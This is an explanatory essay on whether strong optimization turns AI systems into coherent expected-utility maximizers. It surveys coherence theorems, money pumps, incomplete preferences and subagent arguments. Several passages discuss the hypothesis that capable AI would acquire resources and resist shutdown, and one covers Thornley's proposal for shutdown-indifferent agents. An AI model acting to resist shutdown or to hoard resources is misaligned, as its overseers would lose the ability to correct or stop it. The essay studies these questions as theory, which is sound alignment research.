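# Does strong optimization produce sharply defined agents?

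## The claim that vagueness about agency disappears at high capability

An agent is, roughly, a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. A person planning a journey is an agent and a rock rolling down a hill is not, but many systems lie in between, and biologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of them count. Some theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) accept that the term is vague for weak systems but expect the vagueness to disappear before long. They hold that the pressures that make a system highly capable also push it into one sharply definable class of agents. Critics doubt that trained systems converge in this way.

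### Borderline cases

The thermostat is the standard example. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described it as the simplest artifact that can sustain the "intentional stance", his name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain why it sits on the edge. One can describe a thermostat by a rule (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or by a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is different, because "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabolic path unexplained. Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. Let G be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over candidate goals, and D its probability averaged over candidate rules. An observer who starts with even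 odds then has

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

For a thermostat, G and D should be close, so the answer is near one half. It also depends on which goals and rules the observer initially thought likely.

Other definitions do classify the thermostat, but not all in the same way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places it below the minimum for agenthood because it compares a temperature with a setpoint and cannot revise anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The thermostat alone does not meet this definition, because it would behave the same way if the heater were rewired to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does meet it.

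The definitions split differently over whether a bacterium is an agent. Accounts that equate agency with self-maintenance count it as one, while accounts that require deliberation, such as the one in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), do not. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* points out that a chess engine wins however its opponent moves, so it steers the board into checkmate as though it had that goal. But it steers only the board, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, did not pursue the scientific fame that its engineers wanted.

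Humans seem to be a clear case of agents, and Kenton and colleagues treat them as the prototype, because a person who learns that the consequences of an action have changed will usually act differently. They also remark that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some settings and as manipulable as tools in others. A company passes the same test when it changes a price because customers have become more sensitive to price, even though it is made up of people with different aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that it matters little whether one counts a hundred agents or one, provided the whole behaves coherently from outside. That seems right for someone who only has to deal with the company today, but someone who has to predict its behavior after the next change of management may need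 to know about the individual agents within it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system can be judged an agent only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of prior choices by the observer. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a system meets each condition, they argue, depends on one of these choices. The goal condition is the most difficult. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. The observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals count, such as requiring that ascribing the goal helps with prediction. The argument is philosophical and has not yet been formally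 proved, but it isn't limited to weak systems. A defender of convergence could accept that a frame is always necessary and still maintain that every reasonable frame leads to the same answer for highly capable systems.

### Utility, policies and goals

Kenton and colleagues use a toy problem that is enough to fix the basic terms. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy: with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A *utility function* attaches a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the agent; here cheese counts 1 and no cheese 0. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action:

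- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An expected-utility maximizer goes right. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does, given what it has observed so far. In this problem "go right" is a complete policy, while in chess a policy would have to cover every position.

A *terminal goal* is an outcome the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps bring about something else. If cheese is the mouse's terminal goal, reaching the right-hand square is an instrumental goal. If most of the cheese is moved to the left (0.1 on the right, 0.9 on the left), the two expected utilities swap, so a mouse that knows of the move should stop trying to reach the right-hand square but still pursue cheese.

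*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The trainer rewards each attempt only for its end result, not for the steps along the way, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that preceded a reward more likely. Developers train language models in much the same way on tasks whose results a program can check. The reward does not determine the trained system's goal. If the reward is for reaching cheese, a simulated mouse that always goes right earns as much as one that looks for cheese, as long as the cheese stays on the right. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

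### The convergence claim

A system is *crisp* if some precise description fits it non-trivially and predicts what it will do in new cases. *Optimization pressure* is any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well, such as training, natural selection, market competition, or a system's own correction of its mistakes. The convergence claim is that enough optimization pressure pushes capable systems into one crisp class of agents. The usual candidate is the expected-utility maximizer.

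The fullest defence of this claim is *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It argues that inconsistent preferences lead to dominated strategies, which leave an agent worse off by its own lights than another available course of action. The stock example is someone who pays to travel in a circle and ends up where they started. According to the entry, any strong and general optimization process will tend to remove such losses when an easy alternative is available, even if no one involved knows any decision theory. A designer might fix the behaviour, reinforcement learning might train it away, or the system might detect the loss and modify itself. The entry therefore predicts that humans will be unable to name in advance any specific, significant inconsistency in the system's behaviour, because any inconsistency simple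 enough for them to foresee will be easy enough for the system to eliminate. It does not predict perfect rationality, which is impossible with finite computing power.

*The Road to Wanting*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from capability. It compares a driver who memorizes turns ("sharp left at the gas station") with one who learns the street map. Only the second can plan a route between new points. It argues that systems that update a model of the world and search it for plans will likewise outperform systems that run on reflexes, and that behaviour becomes more "wantlike" as optimization adds more of this modelling and search. On this account, the change is gradual, and small amounts of planning are useful well below the human level.

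Neither argument implies that today's systems are sharply defined agents. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the hypothesis that the first human-level AI will behave as if it maximized some utility function from the hypothesis that AI will increasingly behave this way as it moves well beyond human level. The convergence claim depends only on the second hypothesis. This makes it harder to refute, because a defender can always say that an inconsistent system is not yet capable enough.

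The claim matters to alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue what people intend. If it holds, a theory of ideal agents describes the systems that matter most, even if it fits present ones badly, and researchers can work out some of a superhuman system's behaviour before anybody builds it. *There are no coherence theorems* describes, and then attacks, an argument from which writers typically infer that such agents will acquire resources and resist shutdown. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), johnswentworth expects that sufficiently good theorems about which kinds of agent selection produces would go most of the way toward solving the hardest parts of alignment. If the claim fails, this work may describe few systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls it "not at all obvious" that sufficiently capable AI must be agentic. DragonGod, a reviewer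 of johnswentworth's essay, points to base language models, which have learned only to predict text, as powerful artifacts that do not match the traditional picture of an agent. Arbital itself advises against any safety method that would fail catastrophically if the coherence assumption turned out false.

### What might become crisp

The claim is ambiguous as it stands, because several different things about a system could become sharp.

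One thing about a system that can be sharply defined is its choices. They are sharply defined if a single utility function fits them all, which is called *preference coherence*, and also predicts further choices. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, contained a policy network that mapped board positions to moves. According to Orseau and colleagues, the network played at a high level even without the program's tree search. "It wants to win at go" is a short and useful description of its moves. But the network is purely reactive, a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, and its good moves do not show that anything inside it represents winning as a goal.

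A system's internal structure can be crisp even if its behavior is not. The structure is crisp if it has identifiable parts, such as a model of the world, a procedure that searches for plans and a component that evaluates results. An engineer can point to each of these in a car's route planner, but the planner has no destination of its own. If two passengers keep replacing each other's destinations, its turns won't fit any stable ranking of places, even though every part works as designed.

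A terminal goal is crisp if the system pursues some definite outcome for its own sake across changing circumstances. A gambler who wants only money might prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Many people choose this way, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires 0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m), or 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function over sums of money satisfies both. The gambler's goal is still clear, though nobody can locate it in his brain. A strict decision theorist might reply that a goal is not definite until it settles how much risk to accept for it, in which case crisp goals would imply crisp choices. Most worries about AI concern goals in the looser sense of what a system is trying to bring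 about.

### What "in the limit" could mean

Defenders often say that vagueness about agency disappears in a limit, but there is more than one such limit. The simplest is increasing capability, meaning that the system succeeds at harder and more varied tasks. Arbital concedes that capability alone may not make a system coherent. Someone might run a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself. That system could be powerful without ever becoming coherent.

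More training or selection means more rounds of scoring behaviour, which remove only the inconsistencies that lower the score. A flaw that doesn't affect the score can survive any number of rounds. Competition adds rivals who can benefit from waste. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything peripheral the next. A more efficient rival could take its customers, but only if such a rival exists and the waste is large enough to determine which company wins.

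According to Grace, a system will correct its own inconsistencies only if it can detect them, the likely loss is large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of that loss motivates it to become coherent, and it is able to alter its own preferences. She concludes that a pressure toward coherence exists but may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

A system can approach one of these limits without approaching the others. A frozen model, for example, may be capable and heavily trained but have no rivals and no way to edit itself. DragonGod hopes for results like those in computer science, such as the proof that any method of sorting a list by comparing its items needs a number of comparisons that grows at least at a certain rate in the worst case, whatever the hardware. Such proofs are powerful because they ignore detail, but for the same reason they don't show how a method performs on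 a list of a given length. Similarly, a theorem about unlimited optimization would not show how close any actual system comes to the limit.

### What would count as evidence

Fitting a utility function to behaviour after the fact does not support the claim, because any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history above every other. Grace credits this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose example is an agent that only twitches on the ground. A real test would estimate a utility function from one batch of choices and use it to predict choices made in different circumstances. The claim would gain support if such predictions improved as systems became stronger, and more support if systems with different designs and training histories ended up in the same class.

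Even good predictions of this kind would cover only a system's choices. To establish its internal structure, investigators would have to find something like a planner or an evaluator inside capable systems and show that altering it changes behaviour in the expected way. To identify terminal goals, they would have to separate ends from means, as moving the cheese does for the mouse, and see what the system keeps pursuing when the old means no longer serve the old end.

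Highly capable systems would be evidence against the claim if they stayed inconsistent in ways outsiders could predict, despite pressures that should have removed the inconsistency. A *kludge* would also be evidence against it, if it persisted as capability grew. A kludge is a patchwork of context-bound motivations that together score as well as one unified goal would. Arbital allows one exception, for inconsistencies that do the system no harm and so aren't worth even a little computing power to remove. Critics therefore have to show that the inconsistency in their counterexample harms the system, and defenders can't invoke the exception without showing that the inconsistency is harmless.

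## What the coherence theorems prove

Arbital's prediction that strongly optimized systems will look coherent draws on mathematical results, most of them from the mid-twentieth century. Defenders of the convergence claim call these results coherence theorems and take them to show that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Critics reply that none of the theorems shows this. Most of the dispute is about one axiom, completeness, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options.

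### Four axioms and a utility function

The best-known result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
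- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

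An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function from the agent's comparisons. It assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If the agent finds a week in Rome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the week in Rome gets 0.7. Completeness ensures that the agent can make every such comparison, and continuity ensures that some probability makes the lottery exactly as good as the outcome. Independence then allows the lottery and the outcome to replace each other inside larger lotteries. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding a million to each leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

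The gambler in the Allais paradox violates independence, because mixing a 90% chance of nothing into both options reverses his preference for the sure $1 million. But the theorem doesn't imply that he will lose anything, because it doesn't involve any trades. Someone who sees nothing wrong with violating an axiom can reject the conclusion too.

### Savage, Dutch books and Wald

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage started instead from preferences among actions whose results depend on unknown facts, and derived both the utilities and the probabilities from them. An agent who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it stays dry treats rain as more probable. Savage's axioms also include completeness and transitivity, and his proof doesn't involve losses either.

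A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. If he buys both, he pays $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands. A bettor is open to a guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if his degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A similar argument covers people who plan to revise their beliefs by any rule other than the standard one. But these arguments restrict only beliefs, so a bettor whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability can still have preferences that no utility function fits.

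Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the defenders want. Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the year will be wet or dry. Wheat would earn her 4 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, millet would do the reverse, and sheep would earn 1 in either. Sheep are a dominated choice, because tossing a coin between wheat and millet gives her an average of 2 whatever the weather. Sheep also can't be her best choice under any belief about the weather. If the probability of a wet year is w, wheat is worth 4w and millet 4(1 − w), and the larger of these is always at least 2. The theorem shows that, in finite problems like this one, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. So a farmer who avoids dominated choices acts as if she had probabilities. But the theorem, like the example, starts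 with a numerical payoff for every choice in every circumstance. Because numbers can always be ranked, this assumes completeness and transitivity, so the theorem can't be an argument for them.

### A pump for circular preferences

To get from the axioms to losses one needs a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that ends in a sure loss. The simplest one is for circular preferences. In Yudkowsky (2017), *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she holds a slice of mushroom and each swap costs 1 coin:

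- she pays 1 to swap mushroom for pineapple;
- she pays 1 to swap pineapple for onion;
- she pays 1 to swap onion for mushroom.

She ends up with the mushroom slice she started with and 3 fewer coins. If she starts with 30 coins, she runs out after ten such rounds. She would have done better to keep the slice, however she eventually sorts out her tastes.

This diner is short-sighted, however. If she knows that exactly these three offers are coming, and that they stop when she refuses one, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last offer, so accepting onion means ending with mushroom and 3 coins fewer. She would rather have pineapple and 1 coin fewer, so she buys the pineapple, refuses the onion, and ends up with something she prefers to her original slice.

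A different sequence of offers costs her a coin unnecessarily, even with perfect foresight. She first chooses between buying an onion slice for 1 coin and waiting. If she waits, she can take a free pineapple slice or wait again, and if she waits again, she chooses between free onion and free mushroom. She would take mushroom at the last step, so her second choice is effectively between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take pineapple. Her first choice is therefore between onion for a coin and free pineapple. She pays for the onion, although she could have had it for free by waiting twice and then choosing it.

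She could still escape by deciding at the start to wait twice and take the free onion, and then sticking to that plan. A commenter on the essay *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that this kind of commitment defeats money pumps in general, including those used to argue for transitivity. But the plan requires the diner to turn down mushroom at the last step, even though she prefers it to onion. Preferences that an agent must override to avoid waste are a poor guide to what the agent will do, so the case against circular preferences holds up fairly well.

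### Options that cannot be ranked

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley compares a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album. Suppose their owner prefers neither to the other. If she is indifferent, as most people are between two pots of ten dollars, then adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. The fact that she has to choose is no argument against such gaps, since she can choose arbitrarily.

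Suppose someone prefers an egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but can't compare either with a photo album. No utility function fits her preferences, because giving the album the same utility as both options would make them equal to each other, and she prefers one of them. If she starts with the egg and the dollar, her preferences permit her to trade both for the album, and then to trade the album for the egg alone. She would then have only the egg, when she could have kept the dollar too.

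Unlike the diner's preferences, the owner's preferences allow each swap in this pump but don't require it. Thornley proposes a rule for her: *never take an option if you earlier turned down one you prefer to it*. She turned down A-plus when she swapped it for B, and she prefers A-plus to A, so she may not now take A and she keeps the album. Following the rule doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

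Thornley shows that this holds generally for an agent whose strict preferences are transitive, who knows which trades are coming and who can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it forbade Y for being worse than X and made her take Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. She would then have foreseen that turning down X would leave her only worse options, and she wouldn't have done it. The rule does make her choices depend on her history, so predicting them requires knowing what she has turned down. If she is offered A and B with no earlier choices behind her, she may take either, but after giving up A-plus she may take only B.

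On this basis Thornley rejects the inference from the theorems to utility maximizers. The representation theorems don't involve dominated strategies, the Dutch book results don't constrain preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from invulnerability alone but overlooked completeness. Money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, including that the agent doesn't follow a rule like Thornley's. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers a pump for each of the four axioms, but Thornley points out that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they may fail for agents without them.

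### Consistent prices

Yudkowsky's essay also has a stronger argument than the pizza example. He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. If he funds the transplant but not the dialysis machine, he could have saved more people by moving the money. If no reallocation would save more lives, some dollar value per life must fit all his decisions, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. Robert doesn't need to have that value in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, any value in between fits his decisions.

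The argument also applies to someone who wants more than one thing. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back only two or three. Yudkowsky concludes that if no consistent exchange rate fits a person's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left the person with more of one fruit and no less of another. By the same reasoning, Robert must trade off the lives of children and old people at a consistent rate, or he is failing to save someone he could have saved.

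The argument assumes only that Alice prefers more of each fruit to less. It doesn't assume she has decided how many apples an orange is worth, so it works even if her preferences are incomplete. It shows that an efficient set of trades fits some exchange rate, but Alice might settle on two apples per orange this week and three the next, without waste in either week and without having a rate in mind beforehand. Each efficient plan, taken alone, looks like the work of a utility maximizer, but the argument doesn't show that one utility function fits all her plans and predicts the next one.

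### The committee and the contract

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences himself. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't trade it for the other. Such an agent behaves like a committee that needs unanimous consent, where one member wants pepperoni and another wants mushroom. Wentworth calls the members *subagents*. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, with each member maximizing its own utility function. No series of trades can bring the committee back to where it started at a loss, because it accepts only trades that leave no member worse off. His main real-world example was financial markets. They are very hard to exploit, but a market's overall preferences depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and therefore on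 the market's history.

The veto has a drawback that Wentworth missed at the time. It keeps the committee from ending up with something worse than it had, but it can also make the committee miss a sure gain. A committee holding A will refuse B, even if someone would later have offered A-plus, which is better than A, for B.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after a counterargument from Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the committee will tend to abolish its own vetoes. Their example is John and David, who share a pizza and must both agree to any change of topping. The numbers are their utilities:

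| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, this contract might hurt one of them. They can correct for this by letting chance decide whether each veto lapses, with probabilities that keep anchovy exactly as frequent as before. Suppose that over 100 evenings the contract moves them from mushroom to anchovy ten times and from anchovy to pepperoni ten times. They then have pepperoni on ten more evenings, mushroom on ten fewer, and anchovy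 as often as before, so each man gains 10 units in total.

Once both vetoes have lapsed, the pair has a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a gain exists whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. If there is no such trio, the options fall into strictly ranked groups with no preferences inside a group, and each group's rank serves as its utility. So the only preferences that the system has no reason to revise are those of a utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and acknowledge as weak points that the subagents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts, and that they have to agree about which offers are likely to come.

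In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need a contract. It can follow what he calls the Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by every one of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. Otherwise the agent may choose as it likes. If John and David follow the rule and see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they accept both trades, and their preferences stay incomplete. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the gain, but it won't notice, so it will be under no pressure to change.

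A designer, natural selection or a training process might shape a short-sighted agent's preferences so that it loses less. Thornley accepts that this can push the agent toward complete preferences, but only if one choice is a mistake more often than the other. Suppose that in half of all cases choosing B would have led to an offer of A-plus, so that A is the mistake, and in the other half choosing A would have led to B-plus, so that B is the mistake. An agent that chooses A with probability p makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for every p, so a fixed preference between A and B doesn't help. If A is the mistake in 60% of cases, always choosing B lowers the figure to 40%, while teaching the agent to look ahead lowers it to zero. This concession matters more for the convergence claim than the rest of the exchange, because training is this kind of optimizer.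 Whether training completes an agent's preferences or teaches it to look ahead depends on the particular training process, and no theorem settles it.

Wentworth replies that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. John and David, deciding whether to accept anchovy, can't tell whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley answers that an agent can assign probabilities to the later offers and compare the resulting lotteries, but this leads to a dispute about what counts as waste under uncertainty. Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer her the egg plus a dollar for the album. If the offer comes, swapping was better than keeping the egg. If it doesn't, she has the album, which she can't compare with the egg. One commenter calls keeping the egg a dominated strategy, since swapping is never worse and sometimes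 better. Thornley objects that "never worse" includes cases where the egg is better in some respect she cares about, and that the commenter's principle, applied generally, produces circular preferences.

### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes Thornley's side of the argument. It calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit the mistake without requiring it. Petersen's decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, tells the agent to pick any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent who follows this rule while reasoning backwards from the end of the decision tree is invulnerable, even when chance affects what happens. The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with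 a strict preference in it, so it doesn't require completeness or even full transitivity. This result directly challenges Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion, because they had inferred utility maximization from the absence of dominated strategies.

Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually turns the agent into a utility maximizer, as each refusal rules out later options. He argues that it doesn't if the agent knows all the possible continuations. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may walk toward the hay, and an onlooker can then predict where it will end up. But the mule still doesn't prefer hay, and might go for the water tomorrow. If the agent discovers options it had never considered, some gaps may close in practice, but it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are mutually incomparable groups of options. He leaves out the case where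 unforeseen options and chance events occur together.

Wentworth objects that this proves the wrong thing, because he cares about the preferences an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. On his reading, the agent makes one arbitrary choice of plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so they have still been completed, only all at once. Petersen replies that someone who picks B from a menu of A, A-plus and B might pick A-plus from the same menu next time, which would be a contradiction if the first pick had revealed a preference. Both are right, since the agent may be indistinguishable from a maximizer within one long plan even though a single utility function will fail to predict its behaviour across separate plans. An AI system that spends its whole existence on one plan would fit Wentworth's description, but its developers still wouldn't know in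 advance which utility function it would appear to maximize.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to build AI systems that lack any preference between histories in which people shut them down at different times, so that they won't spend resources on hastening or delaying shutdown. If capable agents inevitably complete their preferences, the plan fails. Thornley concedes one gap in the plan, which is that an agent with no obvious reason to complete its preferences also has no obvious reason to keep them incomplete. Acquiring a preference between A and B would never make it do something it now disprefers.

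### Which axioms exploitation supports

The ban on circular strict preferences has the best support. An agent with such preferences either loses or has to act against them, and even Petersen's invulnerable agents must avoid them. Full transitivity has weaker support, because it follows from the absence of cycles only if the agent can rank everything. An agent with gaps in its ranking can have preferences that are free of cycles but not transitive. The Dutch book arguments give similarly good support to the requirement that betting odds obey the laws of probability, provided the agent is willing to bet at its own odds.

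There is also a money pump for agents that violate independence, but it is easier to escape. The Allais gambler starts with a 10% chance of $1 million. He pays a dollar to exchange it for a plan that gives him a 90% chance of $5 million if the 10% event happens. If it does happen, he prefers a sure $1 million and pays another dollar to switch back. He then has what he would have had anyway, minus $2. If the event doesn't happen, he has lost $1. A gambler can escape the pump by sticking to his plan, though he must then refuse a switch he would like to make. A gambler who foresees the switch can also escape by not paying the first dollar. A defender of independence can answer that this second gambler has given up a prospect he preferred only because he can't trust himself. This puts some pressure on agents to satisfy independence, but not on those that can make binding commitments.

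Of the axioms, continuity gets the least support from exploitation arguments. Someone who cares about lives first, and about money only to break ties, violates continuity because no chance of a fortune would make her accept even a slightly higher risk to a life. But she ranks all lotteries in one consistent order and accepts only swaps that move her up that order, so no series of swaps can leave her with a sure loss. An argument for continuity therefore needs a broader notion of exploitation.

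Philosophers also dispute completeness. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls it "normatively dubious", and Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue for revising decision theory because incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. But giving up completeness creates other problems. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of slightly better prizes, so it seems the owner should prefer it. Yet however the coin fell, she can't say that what is in the left box is better than what is in the right. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must still prefer the left box. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative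 Dominance*, proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the plausible principle that a better lottery must contain at least one outcome better than some outcome of the worse one.

These difficulties may give a philosopher reason to think that a rational agent ranks everything, but they aren't losses, so an optimizer that removes only losses need not remove them. Exploitation arguments therefore support a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. Agents in this class have orderly beliefs and no cycles in their preferences, but some have gaps in their preferences that they fill differently on different occasions.

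## Whether avoiding exploitation makes a system a unified agent

Even if the defenders of the coherence theorems are right about every axiom, including completeness, the theorems show only that a system that avoids sure losses acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Such a system might still have no goal that anyone could recognize or use to predict what it does next. Rohin Shah raised this objection to arguments that use the theorems to predict dangerous AI.

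### Every behaviour maximizes something

Shah's twitching robot shows how easy it is to be a maximizer. Suppose its motors follow a fixed list of random numbers. Anyone who knows the list can define a utility function over whole histories of the world:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the robot would take, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can assign 1 to the robot twitching exactly as it does and 0 to anything else. The robot is then certain to get 1, so it maximizes expected utility and never loses anything by this measure. The same construction works for a program that always picks the option labelled "A", or for a rock.

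It also allows for behaviour that looks wasteful. The standard example of incoherence is someone who pays to travel in a circle, but Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that this describes an ordinary trip to Paris. The traveller pays to get there and back and ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris.

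A robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible would guard its power supply and might take electricity from other machines. Shah's robot lets its battery run down, and the function above gives that history a 1 as well. Both robots maximize something, but only the first has the kind of goal that worries people.

Shah also asks what the theorems would imply in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything exactly. Independence and continuity are about lotteries, so they would restrict almost nothing. The AI would only have to rank outcomes without going in circles. A superhuman AI would probably still be dangerous in that world. If so, the danger must come from which outcomes it ranks highly, and the theorems don't determine that ranking.

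### Fixing the outcomes in advance

A utility function is useful when it summarizes many choices in a few numbers. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and an unlimited number of lotteries, but if the axioms hold, ten numbers determine every choice among them. An observer can estimate those numbers from some choices and predict the rest, because the same ten outcomes recur. If each outcome is an entire history of the world, none recurs, and the observer can assign a number only after seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

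Defenders of the theorems therefore reply that the results have content once somebody decides, before observing the system, what counts as an outcome and what counts as a resource. If a biologist stipulates that a swimming bacterium uses energy to get food, for example, the theorems imply that it won't regularly choose a route that uses more energy and yields less food than another. Observation could refute that. Shah accepts this but objects that the stipulation needs a basis, such as evidence that there is some resource the system doesn't value for its own sake. In the hospital example, Yudkowsky supplied the stipulation himself by saying that Robert cares only about saving lives.

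Yudkowsky argues that training will remove any preference an AI system has for going in circles, because an environment that scores later results will give circular strategies a lower score. This is a good reason to expect little waste *as the trainer measures it*, but it depends on what developers choose to reward, not on a theorem. The argument also doesn't settle what the system will treat as a loss in other environments. A mouse that always goes right wastes nothing while the cheese stays on the right, but that doesn't show whether it would count missing the cheese as a loss if the cheese moved.

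One commenter on Shah's argument imagines schoolchildren playing a pretend stock market who care only about making the displayed prices hit their favourite numbers. They pass up easy profits but lose nothing they care about. Another commenter replies that these children will soon run out of pretend money, and then the profit-seekers will set the prices. That is right if players need money to keep playing, but a teacher who topped up every account each morning would remove the pressure to seek profit.

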